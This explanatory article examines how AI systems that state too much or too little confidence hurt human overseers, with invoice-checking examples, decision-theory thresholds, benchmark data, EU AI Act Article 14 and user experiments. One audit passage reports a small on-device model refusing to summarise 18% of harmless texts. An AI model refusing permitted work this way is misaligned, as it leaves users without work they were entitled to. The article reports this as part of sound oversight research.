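# AI overconfidence and underconfidence: which harms human oversight more

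## What overconfidence and underconfidence mean for a person overseeing an AI

A person overseeing an artificial intelligence (AI) system decides whether to accept, check or reject what it produces. Few overseers can check everything, since a full check often takes as long as the work itself. Many rely on the system's confidence, an estimate of how likely an output is to be right. It may appear as a percentage, as a word such as "probably", or only as the presence or absence of a hedge. A system is overconfident if its stated confidence is higher than its actual accuracy, and underconfident if it is lower. Overconfidence leads overseers to accept errors, while underconfidence leads them to spend time checking outputs that didn't need it. These unnecessary checks may also wear down their attention, so that they miss errors.

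For example, a clerk who pays suppliers' invoices might use an AI system that reads each scanned invoice, fills in the amount due and displays its confidence in that amount. The clerk pays any invoice at 90% or above and opens the scan for any below that.

| | The amount is right | The amount is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of 90% or more | The clerk pays, and nobody loses any time | The clerk pays the wrong sum and may never find out |
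| Confidence below 90% | The clerk opens the scan, finds nothing to correct and loses two minutes | The clerk opens the scan and corrects the amount |

Overconfidence moves invoices up this table, which saves the clerk two minutes when the amount is correct but removes the only check before payment when it is wrong. Underconfidence moves invoices down, so she wastes time on correct amounts but catches some wrong ones before they are paid. The size of the error matters less than whether it moves an invoice across her threshold for checking. If the system displays 99% where 93% would be accurate, it is overconfident by six points, but she does nothing differently. If it displays 91% where 85% would be accurate, the same six points make her skip a check she would otherwise have made. The right threshold depends on how much money a wrong payment loses compared with the time it takes to look at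 the scan.

Underconfidence is also easier for the clerk to notice. Each time she checks an invoice needlessly, she sees a correct amount, so after a month she has plenty of evidence. The wrong amounts in the upper row are on invoices she never opened, so she will hear of them only if a supplier complains.

Over-reliance, which some studies call misuse, means accepting an output that is wrong. Under-reliance, or disuse, means rejecting an output that is right. A clerk under-relies on the system if she replaces its correct amounts with her own mistaken readings. If she opens a scan and then pays the correct amount, she has lost time but has not under-relied on the system.

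Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking it oneself. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the automation gave no alert, from errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction. In one of their examples, which involves no AI, faulty accounting software at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters because the software's users preferred to believe in hundreds of thefts rather than a fault in the system. Warnings do not always help. The driver who died in the first fatal US accident involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts. Kahn and colleagues also include the case of the US Navy's AEGIS combat system, where a bias against the automation did the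 harm.

### Calibration and discrimination

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well a system's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high or low its confidence is overall. A system can have either property without the other.

Suppose four AI systems read the same 100 invoices, of which 50 are clean prints and 50 are smudged. Each system reads 48 of the clean invoices and 32 of the smudged ones correctly, for a total of 80. The systems differ only in the confidence they display.

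| System | Confidence on clean prints (48 of 50 right) | Confidence on smudged prints (32 of 50 right) | Calibrated? | Discriminates? | Scans the clerk opens | Wrong amounts she pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 64% | Yes | Yes | 50 | 2 |
| B | 80% | 80% | Yes | No | 100 | 0 |
| C | 99% | 92% | No, overconfident | Yes | 0 | 20 |
| D | 70% | 40% | No, underconfident | Yes | 100 | 0 |

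System B is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the clerk choose what to check, because wherever she draws her line, she opens every scan or none. System C ranks the invoices as well as system A, but all the numbers it displays are above 90%, so all 20 errors go through. If the clerk knew how C's numbers were distributed, she could get A's result by moving her line to 95%, and with D she could do the same by moving it to 50%. An overseer can therefore correct for numbers that are generally too high or too low if she knows about the problem, but she can't correct for a lack of discrimination.

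Researchers commonly measure discrimination with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. Perfect separation gives 1 and random guessing gives 0.5. Systems A, C and D score 0.75, and B scores 0.5. Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. To calculate it, they sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. The error is zero for A and B, 15.5 percentage points for C and 25 for D.

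That last measure ignores whether a system is overconfident or underconfident, so it ranks C above D even though the clerk pays 20 wrong amounts with C and none with D. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports average confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for an overconfident system and negative for an underconfident one. Symmetric calibration means aiming to match confidence to accuracy and treating errors in either direction as equally bad. It is the natural aim for a developer who does not know how an overseer will use the number. The alternative is biased confidence reporting, in which a system deliberately states a confidence above or below what its accuracy warrants because one kind of error harms the overseer more than the other.

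The general level of a model's confidence scores can shift with details that an overseer never sees, which changes how many outputs a fixed rule sends for review. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics under eight set-ups, which differed, for instance, in whether the instructions included examples. Accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but a rule sending every output that scored below 0.99 to a human reviewer would have flagged 0.9% of outputs (about 11 questions) in one set-up and 41.0% (about 490) in another. The score was a probability taken from inside the model, not a confidence the model stated. When the model reasoned before answering, the procedure could read the score too early, so part of the difference may come from how the scores were extracted.

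### Systems that do work and systems that look for faults

The invoice reader performs a task, and its overconfidence hides errors. Suppose the firm adds a second system to check whether suppliers have billed twice. It can raise a false alarm or miss a duplicate, and overconfidence can cause either. If it reports duplicates with 95% confidence but is right only 40% of the time, the clerk holds back valid payments and calls suppliers unnecessarily. If it reports with 99% confidence that invoices are sound, but one in ten of them is a duplicate, nobody checks them and the firm pays some bills twice.

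The ambiguity arises because the question has two possible answers, so a 70% probability that an invoice is a duplicate is also a 30% probability that it is not. A system that overestimates the chance of duplication is therefore both overconfident about faults and underconfident about sound invoices. For a system that looks for faults, it is clearer to ask whether it overestimates the chance of a fault, which causes false alarms, or underestimates it, which causes misses. An experiment in which people do worse with an overconfident adviser therefore does not establish how they would do with a fault-finder that raises too many alarms.

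Many AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, both do the work and decide when to pass a decision to a human, which is called escalation. An agent that is overconfident about its work escalates too rarely, so the overseer misses decisions that needed her. An underconfident agent escalates too often, and the needless requests are false alarms. These can cause alarm fatigue, a slower or weaker response to warnings after many that needed no action. If the clerk develops it, she still opens the scan but no longer reads it closely, and the table's lower right-hand cell is no longer accurate.

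### Which way current models err

Language models are, on average, overconfident when asked to state their confidence as a number. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on six sets of questions and found that stated confidence averaged 88%, while accuracy averaged 79%. The models came out in 2024 and 2025 and are well behind those in use at the end of 2026. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test and when judging whether a given answer was false. All but the smallest model were underconfident on science questions and school reading comprehension, where the models did well.

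The researchers built a test called LifeEval to separate difficulty from subject matter. A model receives a person's sex and a minimum age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the true probability. For the one-year margin, the hardest, the models stated 34.2% on average, while the true figure was 9.6%. For the 20-year margin, they stated 80.5%, while the true figure was 92.0%. Psychologists have long found the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. As a task gets harder or easier, confidence changes less than accuracy does. The researchers point out that the nine-point average therefore depends partly on how many hard questions they included.

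The LifeEval averages suggest that the harm from overconfidence or underconfidence depends on which answers an overseer checks, not only on where errors are most common. A clerk who checks every answer marked below 90% would check an answer to one of the hardest questions whether the system marked it 34% or, correctly, 10%, so the 25 points of overconfidence there make no difference to her. The 11 or 12 points of underconfidence on the easiest questions do affect her, because they lead her to check answers that are right 92% of the time and that she would otherwise accept. An overseer who checks only answers marked below 30% would be affected by the overconfidence instead, because she would accept the answers marked 34%.

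The 11 models also varied widely around the overall averages. On LifeEval, the five models marketed as reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, stated an average confidence of 53.5% and scored 54.2%. The six ordinary chat models stated 66.5% and scored 52.8%. The correlation between stated confidence and the true chance of being right was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. Claude Haiku 3, an Anthropic model from 2024, stated about 80% on average. Its stated confidence barely changed with difficulty, so its overconfidence rose almost point for point as the questions got harder. LifeEval is an unusual task, and the life tables may have been in the models' training data, so the close match between the reasoning models' average confidence and accuracy may not carry over to other work.

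For the newest models, the evidence comes instead from a benchmark run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which asks factual questions that a model may decline to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes it as measuring both recall and the ability to abstain when knowledge is insufficient. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which it defines as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct (wrong answers, partial answers and questions not attempted).

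These rates differ greatly between leading models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October 2026 rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its successor Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives November rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 11% of the other 42 in every 100, so an overseer would see between four and five wrong answers per 100 questions. At the same accuracy, a rate of 50% would have produced 21 wrong answers.

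The hallucination rate measures how willing a model is to answer, not how confident it says it is. A wrong answer marked as 30% likely would count as a hallucination, though an overseer would have had fair warning. A model that never declined would score 100% even if it were wrong only once in a thousand questions. The rate is also a poor guide to underconfidence, because it falls when a model declines a question it could have answered correctly. Argon may have declined some such questions, since Carbon had both a higher hallucination rate and accuracy ten points higher. But Carbon is also the stronger model, which could explain its higher accuracy, and the figures cannot separate the two explanations. A model can guess less without giving fewer right answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had cut the rate to 51%, from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, without losing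 accuracy.

Models guess partly because of how developers grade them. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that a test that gives credit for right answers and no penalty for wrong ones rewards models, and the laboratories that train them, for attempting every question. Michael and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings has a similar effect. If raters prefer an assured tone, the model learns to report more confidence than it should.

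A single model can also fail in both directions. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) audited the small on-device language model that Apple offers to app developers. When given 110 questions with a false premise, such as a question about a property of something that does not exist, the model answered 69% of them with high confidence. It also refused to summarise 18% of 310 harmless texts, while three other small models refused none. These refusals are underconfidence only in their effect, which is that the user has to do the work herself. They came from the model's safety restrictions, not from a low estimate of its own accuracy.

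The same audit provides a real case of stated confidence that fails to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On factual questions, the Apple model's stated confidence averaged 98.8%, but its AUROC was 0.47, no better than chance. The three comparison models scored 0.47 to 0.52. Other visible features of the answers would have helped a user little, since a classifier trained on 15 of them, including length and hedging, reached only 0.55. Asking the model the same question several times and withholding the answer when the replies disagreed cut confident answers to false-premise questions from 75% to 3%, though it required running the model more often and left more questions unanswered. An overseer may therefore be able to get the information they need even when the model's stated confidence provides none of it.

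### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while those systems are in use. It mentions the danger of over-reliance but not under-reliance. Paragraph 4(b), in the text of the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider to supply the system in a way that lets overseers remain aware of a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, a tendency the paragraph calls automation bias.

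Some of its other provisions apply equally to overconfidence and underconfidence. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and to interpret its output correctly, and a person who rejects good answers because the displayed confidence is too low has done neither. Paragraph 4(d) gives overseers the power to disregard or override an output but does not caution them against overriding a correct one. This emphasis fits the article's stated purpose of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Underconfidence that only wastes a clerk's afternoon poses no such risk, but it may well pose one if it leads someone to dismiss a correct warning.

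For remote biometric identification, which includes recognising faces at a distance, the article goes further and gives the overseer no discretion. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, whatever confidence the system displays. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. Yorke found a related gap in 37 British and EU documents on the use of AI in public services. Both sets of documents expect human oversight, but their reporting requirements do not consistently cover how outputs are chosen for review.

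Article 14 does not yet apply. Under an amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed high-risk areas, which the European Commission says include employment, education and border control. For AI built into products such as lifts or toys, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

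## What decision theory says each error costs

The clerk who opens the scan of any invoice with a confidence below 90% is weighing the minutes a check takes against the harm a wrong payment does. Decision theory, which studies how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, gives a rule for setting her threshold. The same rule gives the loss from each overconfident or underconfident report.

### The checking threshold

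Let L be the loss from accepting a wrong output and k the cost of a check, in the same unit. Assume for now that a check always finds the error. If an output has a chance p of being right, accepting it costs L(1 − p) on average, because it is wrong with a chance of 1 − p. Checking it costs k whether it is right or wrong. A check therefore pays when L(1 − p) is larger than k, which happens when p is below

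t = 1 − k/L

This is the checking threshold. The clerk should set it at 90% if a wrong payment loses her 20 minutes in phone calls, or the equivalent in money, because that is ten times the two minutes a check takes. She should set it at 99% if the loss is equivalent to 200 minutes, and never check if the loss is no greater than the time a check takes. If correcting an error takes a further effort r, L − r replaces L in the formula.

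The rule goes back to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that may decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) states that a classifier should decline when the probability of its best answer is at most 1 − c, where c is the cost of declining as a fraction of the cost of a mistake. This c corresponds to k/L.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a general version with a separate cost for each combination of decision and outcome. For a choice between accepting and checking, the formula reduces to checking when the chance of an error exceeds k/L. It can be right to act on the less likely possibility, as when a bank refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate. In Elkan's example, refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20 and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20.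 Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment once the chance of fraud passes about 4%, but a $100 payment only above about 15%. A clerk who uses the same confidence threshold for all her invoices will likewise check too many small ones and too few large ones, even if the confidence she sees is perfectly calibrated.

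### What a misstated confidence costs

Suppose the AI misstates p and the overseer acts on the reported value. If p is below t but the reported value is above it, she accepts an output she should have checked. Her expected loss is L(1 − p) instead of k, an increase of L(t − p). If p is above t but the reported value is below it, she checks an output she should have accepted, and her expected loss rises by L(p − t). In both cases, the added loss is L times the distance between p and t.

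A misstatement of confidence causes no loss unless it moves the stated confidence across the threshold t. Small misstatements therefore matter mostly for outputs near t, and *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* reports the same for medical risk estimates. Each of these mistakes adds little expected loss, because accepting and checking have the same expected loss at t.

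Overconfidence and underconfidence differ in how large a loss a single mistake can cause. The worst overconfident report leads someone to accept an output that is certain to be wrong (p = 0), which loses L − k more than checking it would. The worst underconfident report leads them to check an output that is certain to be right, which wastes k. At a threshold of 90%, the loss from the worst overconfident mistake is nine times as large as the loss from the worst underconfident one, and at 99% it is 99 times as large. The order reverses only if k is more than half of L.

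A developer often does not know which threshold an overseer will use. If L is fixed and every threshold from 0 to 100% is equally likely, reporting r when the true chance is p adds an average loss of L(r − p)²/2. This loss depends only on the size of the gap, which is why a scoring rule based on squared error treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike. Thresholds in oversight are unlikely to be spread so evenly, because people mostly check work where an error would be far worse than the effort of a check. If thresholds are spread evenly between 90% and 100% instead, reporting 95% where 80% is accurate causes five times the loss of reporting 80% where 95% is accurate. Both reports are off by 15 points and cross the thresholds between 90% and 95%, but a true chance of 80% is further from those thresholds than a true chance of 95%.

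### A worked example

The worst cases don't account for how many outputs fall on each side of the threshold. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, of which 900 have a 98% chance of being right and 100 have a 60% chance. On average, 18 of the 900 and 40 of the 100 are wrong, 58 in all. Each check costs 1. The table compares a calibrated AI with one that rates every output above the overseer's threshold and one that rates every output below it.

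| What the AI reports | Total cost if an error costs 10 (threshold 90%) | Total cost if an error costs 100 (threshold 99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated confidence | 280 (100 checks, 18 errors accepted) | 1,000 (1,000 checks, no errors accepted) |
| Every output looks safe | 580 (no checks, 58 errors accepted) | 5,800 (no checks, 58 errors accepted) |
| Every output looks doubtful | 1,000 (1,000 checks, no errors accepted) | 1,000 (1,000 checks, no errors accepted) |

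When an error costs 10, underconfidence adds more to the total cost than overconfidence does, even though its worst single case is a ninth as large. Accepting a doubtful output loses 10 × (0.90 − 0.60) = 3, while needlessly checking a safer one loses 10 × (0.98 − 0.90) = 0.8. But there are nine times as many safer outputs, so the needless checks add 720 to the calibrated total and the missed checks add 300. When an error costs 100, even an output with a 98% chance of being right is worth checking, so underconfidence adds nothing to the calibrated total, while overconfidence multiplies it almost sixfold.

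Accepting everything becomes worse than checking everything once the loss from an error exceeds about 17 times the loss from a check (1,000 checks divided by 58 errors). This threshold depends on the AI's average error rate. Accepting everything is the worse policy only if that rate is above k/L, the loss from a check divided by the loss from an error. As models improve and errors become rarer, an error has to do more harm relative to a check for blanket overconfidence to remain the worse fault.

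The AI's stated confidence need not be far off to do this damage. When an error costs 10, understating confidence by nine points takes the safer outputs from 98% to 89%, and the overseer checks all 1,000 outputs. Overstating it changes nothing until the gap exceeds 30 points, because the doubtful outputs start at 60% and the threshold is 90%. When an error costs 100, overstating confidence by a little over one point lifts the 900 safer outputs past the threshold, so the overseer stops checking them and the total cost rises from 1,000 to 1,900.

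### When the overseer cannot check everything

An overseer told to check 1,000 outputs may have time for only 200. If an error causes a loss of 10, this limit makes no difference with a calibrated AI, because she wants to check only 100.

| What the AI reports | Checks made | Errors let through | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated confidence | 100 | 18 | 280 |
| Every output looks safe | 0 | 58 | 580 |
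| Every output looks equally doubtful | 200, at random | about 46 | about 664 |
| Every output looks doubtful, the worst ones most of all | 200, lowest confidence first | 16 | 360 |

With only 200 checks, uniform doubt lets errors through. Because all the outputs look alike, the checks are random and find a fifth of the errors, leaving about 46. That is fewer than the 58 that uniform confidence lets through, but the total cost is higher because a random check costs 1 and saves only 0.58 on average. The limit does more harm when each error costs more. At 100 per error, uniform doubt cost no more than calibrated confidence when checks were unlimited. With 200 checks, it costs 4,840, compared with 1,800 for a calibrated AI.

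Most of this harm disappears if the AI still reports lower confidence in the outputs that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose it reports 70% for the safer outputs and 40% for the doubtful ones. The overseer checks all 100 doubtful outputs first, then uses her other 100 checks on safer ones. She lets 16 errors through, two fewer than with calibrated reports, and wastes some effort finding those two.

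The same holds for an overconfident AI if the overseer works to a quota instead of a threshold. An overseer told to check the 200 least confident outputs will check the same ones whether the AI reports 70% and 40% or 99.9% and 99%. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) prove that with a fixed number of reviews, any change to the scores that keeps their order leaves the decisions unchanged, so the scores need to discriminate but don't need to be calibrated. They also show that the error rate among unreviewed outputs equals the overall error rate times the share of errors not caught, divided by the share of outputs not reviewed. In the example, checking the least confident outputs lowers this rate from 5.8% to 2%, while random checks leave it at 5.8%.

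A confidence score that ranks answers well on average may still miss many errors when people can review only a few answers. Gulati and Wunder prove that, for a given error rate, AUROC reflects the share of errors caught averaged over every possible review quota, so a quota of 80% counts as much as one of 5%. Using three open models and two sets of mathematics problems, they compared the probability each model gave to a "yes" verdict when judging its own answers with a score they trained on the model's internal activity. For one model and problem set, they could not establish a difference in AUROC between the two scores, but the internal score caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors when only one answer in 20 was reviewed. Across all six combinations of model and problem set, the gain ranged from 1.3 to 22.5 points. Training the internal score requires answers already marked right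 or wrong, and it did less well when applied to another problem set under different running conditions.

Some systems give an overseer no ranking of outputs by confidence. *The Checking Problem (2026)*, on AI in regulated firms, describes reviewers who inspect the least confident outputs first and have no basis for choosing which to check first when a tool states no confidence. A confidence score that fails to separate right answers from wrong ones, like the Apple model's, is little better, because checking a fixed number of the least confident answers is then close to checking a random sample.

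### When reports are worse than no reports

An overseer can always ignore the AI's confidence and check every output or none. Medical statisticians have studied the equivalent choice for risk models, which estimate a patient's chance of having or developing a disease. A doctor can treat the patients whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold, treat everyone, or treat no one. Their results can be read as results about oversight, with a wrong output as the disease and a check as the treatment. An overconfident AI then corresponds to a model that underestimates risk.

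In *Calibration of Risk Prediction Models*, Van Calster and Vickers (2015) simulated models with several levels of discrimination for diseases affecting 1%, 20% or 70% of patients, then distorted the models' risk estimates. They measured the result by net benefit, which counts the sick patients a doctor treats and subtracts a penalty for each healthy patient treated. The penalty depends on the risk threshold at which the doctor treats. At a 20% threshold, treating one sick patient offsets needlessly treating four healthy ones.

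Every distortion lowered net benefit, but its direction determined when the model became worse than having no model. A model that underestimated risk could do worse than treating everyone if the doctor's threshold was below the disease rate, and one that overestimated risk could do worse than treating no one if the threshold was above it. The worked example, with an error rate of 5.8%, fits this pattern. The risk at which a check becomes worthwhile is 10% if an error is 10 times as bad as a check, and 1% if it is 100 times as bad. At the 10% threshold, uniform doubt is worse than accepting everything, and at the 1% threshold, uniform confidence is worse than checking everything.

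Estimates that were too extreme, with low risks too low and high risks too high, could be harmful at thresholds on either side of the disease rate. Estimates that were too close to the average lost some benefit but never did worse than treating everyone or no one. The hard-easy effect, in which a language model's confidence varies less than its accuracy, is this milder kind of miscalibration if the model's average confidence is about right. Better discrimination reduced the loss from every kind of miscalibration.

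Van Calster and Vickers found cases of both failures in earlier clinical studies. A version of the Framingham heart risk score overestimated British patients' ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, which 6.6% of the women and 8.7% of the men developed. Doctors who used the score to treat at risks of about 20% or more would have done better to treat no one. Another model underestimated the lower risks in a group of men referred for prostate biopsy, 40.7% of whom had cancer. At some thresholds below that rate, biopsying everyone would have been better than using the model.

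*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) uses two observed rates to compare a model with treating no one and treating everyone. The model beats treating no one if the patients it marks as high-risk fall ill more often than the threshold, and it beats treating everyone if those it marks as low-risk fall ill less often than the threshold. An overseer can apply both tests to an AI. She gets the first rate from her ordinary checks, but for the second she must check a sample of the outputs she would normally accept.

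Confirming that an error rate is low can take a large sample. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies a standard statistical result that 95% confidence that an error rate is below some limit requires roughly three divided by that limit in clean checks. If checking is worthwhile only when the risk of error exceeds 10%, the overseer needs 29 clean checks, but a 1% threshold raises that to 299.

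### Choosing a threshold when calibration is uncertain

An overseer often knows only that an AI's confidence may be off by some amount, in either direction. For this case, Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, choose the threshold that minimises worst-case regret, the most by which a threshold could do worse than the best threshold in hindsight.

Suppose a patient has a 4% predicted risk of disease, and treatment is worthwhile above 5%. That threshold means treating a sick patient does 19 times as much good as treating a healthy one does harm. Leaving the patient untreated may therefore be a grave mistake if the model underestimates the risk, while treating does little harm if the model overestimates it. Treating this patient seems wise, but lowering the threshold for everyone also leads to more needless treatment.

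The solution depends on how the risk threshold compares with α, the most by which any group of predictions may be off. If the threshold is between α and 100% minus α, it should stay where it is. If it is below α, it should move towards zero, and if the original threshold is less than half of α, the doctor should treat everyone. Consider an overseer for whom checking is worthwhile above a 10% risk of error. If the AI may be off by up to ten points, she should keep that threshold. If it may be off by 15 points, she should check any output with a stated confidence below 95% instead of 90%. If checking is worthwhile above a 1% risk and the AI may be off by two points or more, she should check everything. When checking an output is nearly as bad as accepting an error, the same reasoning leads to accepting everything.

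This kind of caution can be excessive. Rothblum and Yona tested a closely related formula, based on average miscalibration, on data from 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injury, 23% of whom died within six months. Moving the threshold helped when they trained the model on few patients, and when they applied it to patients who had been short of oxygen, for whom it was badly calibrated. With more training data, allowing for a large miscalibration did more harm than good. The results support leaning towards extra checks when errors are very harmful and calibration is doubtful, but not as a general habit.

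### Checks that take effort and miss errors

The calculations so far assume that a check always finds the error. If it finds only a share s of errors, each error it misses still costs L, and the threshold drops to 1 − k/(sL). When an error costs ten times as much as a check and checks find half the errors, checking is worthwhile below 80% confidence instead of 90%. Poor checks also make underconfidence less safe. In the example where an error costs 100, checking every output at that detection rate would leave 29 errors in place and cost 3,900 instead of 1,000. Accepting everything would still cost more, at 5,800.

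The overseer also decides how thoroughly to check. Lijo treats a check as a search in which the chance of finding an error rises with time, quickly at first and then more slowly. The best amount of checking then grows with the error rate the overseer expects. Misstated confidence can therefore do harm without crossing any threshold, because it leads the overseer to check for too long or too briefly.

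In Lijo's illustration, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair and 600 minutes to deal with if it gets through. Checking saves time on average if more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. If well over a tenth are wrong and the worker believes the rate is ten times lower, she saves about 12 minutes of work per draft, but the extra missed errors leave her 33.5 minutes worse off overall than if her belief were accurate. Believing the rate is ten times too high leaves her about seven minutes worse off. Lijo concludes that it is better to err "in the paranoid direction". The figures depend on the assumed search curve, but under any curve, believing the error rate is lower never leads to more checking or fewer missed errors.

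Lijo also ran a small experiment with AI models as the reviewers instead of people. One model checked the nine figures in each short brief against company filings. When its instructions gave an error rate that was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer figures per brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. When the instructions gave the true rate, the model tended to check either everything or nothing, and it switched near the break-even point implied by the stated costs. This behavior is closer to the simple threshold rule than to Lijo's gradual one.

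*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) adds the option of doing the work by hand. A worker in its model can do the task herself, hand it to the AI and verify the result, or hand it over without verifying. A small difference in her ability to find errors can abruptly change which option she chooses. In one set of calculations, the AI is right 65% of the time. Workers who believe it is right 70% of the time hand over more work unchecked, and more of them end up producing worse work than they did without AI. Workers who believe it is right 60% of the time do more by hand, which reduces both the losses and the gains from using AI. Underconfidence can therefore lose the benefit of a useful tool as well as waste time on needless checks.

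Workers who are short of time can leave AI output unchecked even when their beliefs are accurate. When Huang and colleagues limit workers' time, some who would have done the task by hand no longer can. Those who are poor at finding errors gain little from verifying, so they accept the AI's output as it is.

Their model also separates the worker's costs from the institution's. Suppose a wrong payment costs the firm 100 but costs the clerk only 10, in embarrassment and extra work. With a calibrated AI, her best threshold is 90%, so she accepts the 900 safer invoices and checks the rest. This costs the firm 1,900 (1,800 in errors and 100 in checks), while checking every invoice would cost 1,000. An AI that made every invoice look doubtful would lead her to check them all, so in this case underconfidence would save the firm money for as long as she kept acting on the AI's doubts.

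Huang and colleagues use data on clinicians reading chest X-rays to show how a firm might estimate how well its workers check AI output. Their equations imply that one clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. This estimate is fragile because it comes from 38 cases and depends on a difference of one case between the clinician with the AI (15 right) and the AI alone (14 right). Still, it shows how far a real check may fall short of one that always finds the error.

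### Tiredness and changing trust

The formulas assume the thousandth check is as good as the first. Research on learning to defer, which trains AI systems to pass selected cases to a human expert, has mostly made the same assumption. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) instead models an expert whose accuracy first rises with practice and then falls as the cases add up. In one version, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and then falls towards 70%. A system trained to account for this workload made more accurate joint decisions with the expert than existing methods that passed on the same share of cases. The experts were simulated, so the result depends on the assumed curve and doesn't measure how fast real overseers tire.

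Tiredness can remove much of the safety that underconfidence seems to provide. Suppose the overseer in the worked example checks all 1,000 outputs but gets tired and finds only 70% of the errors overall. She lets about 17 through, almost as many as the 18 she would accept with a calibrated AI and a tenth as many checks. But tiredness alone cannot make blanket underconfidence let through more errors than blanket overconfidence, because an overseer who accepts everything catches none. Blanket underconfidence could do worse only if she replaced correct outputs with wrong ones of her own.

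Trust is harder to fit into the formulas because they assume that the overseer keeps acting on the AI's reports, however they turn out. If every output looks doubtful, she will find nothing wrong in 942 of 1,000 checks and may stop checking. All 58 errors then go through, as they do with an overconfident AI. When an error costs 100, this raises the cost of underconfidence from 1,000 to 5,800. Experiments are needed to measure how quickly people lose trust in such reports.

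A needless check may also be worth more than the formulas imply, because the overseer learns from it how reliable the AI is. *When Should Users Check? (2025)* models when people should confirm the steps of an AI agent's work, and the only loss it counts is time. It argues that as agents make fewer errors, checks serve less to catch errors than to keep users' trust accurate and prevent complacency. The threshold rule leaves out this benefit because it counts every check of a correct output as a loss.

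## Experiments that show people a confidence set too high or too low

The formulas give the loss when an overseer acts on a misstated confidence, but real people may not follow them. Experimenters test this by changing only the confidence shown beside an AI's answers. Usually a participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer and its confidence, and then gives a final answer. She can seldom look up the truth, so she must choose between her own answer and the AI's. Her threshold for accepting the AI's answer is therefore her own chance of being right, not the effort of checking.

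### A ten-point shift in either direction

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People got 65.1% of these photos right without help. The AI, a script with fixed answers and confidence scores, got 70% right. Its confidence scores averaged 70% for one group of 42 people, matching its accuracy, 60% for a second group of 42, and 80% for a third. Participants judged ten practice photos and then 30 more, and nobody told them which answers were right.

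| | Underconfident AI (average 60%) | Calibrated AI (average 70%) | Overconfident AI (average 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy after seeing the AI's answer | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |
| Adoption rate (switching to the AI's answer) | 40.5% | 57.0% | 69.6% |
| Over-reliance, or "misuse", rate | 29.6% | 28.2% | 41.3% |
| Under-reliance, or "disuse", rate | 83.3% | 73.0% | 73.2% |
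| Share who noticed that the confidence was off | 28.6% | | 26.2% |

Shifting the AI's confidence in either direction removed about two-fifths of the benefit of its help. Under-reliance rates are high even with calibrated confidence, apparently because they include photos on which the person had already chosen the AI's correct answer and had nothing to change. The differences between groups are therefore more informative than the rates themselves. These figures, and those for the second experiment below, come from the 2024 version of the paper, which the researchers revised and retitled in 2025.

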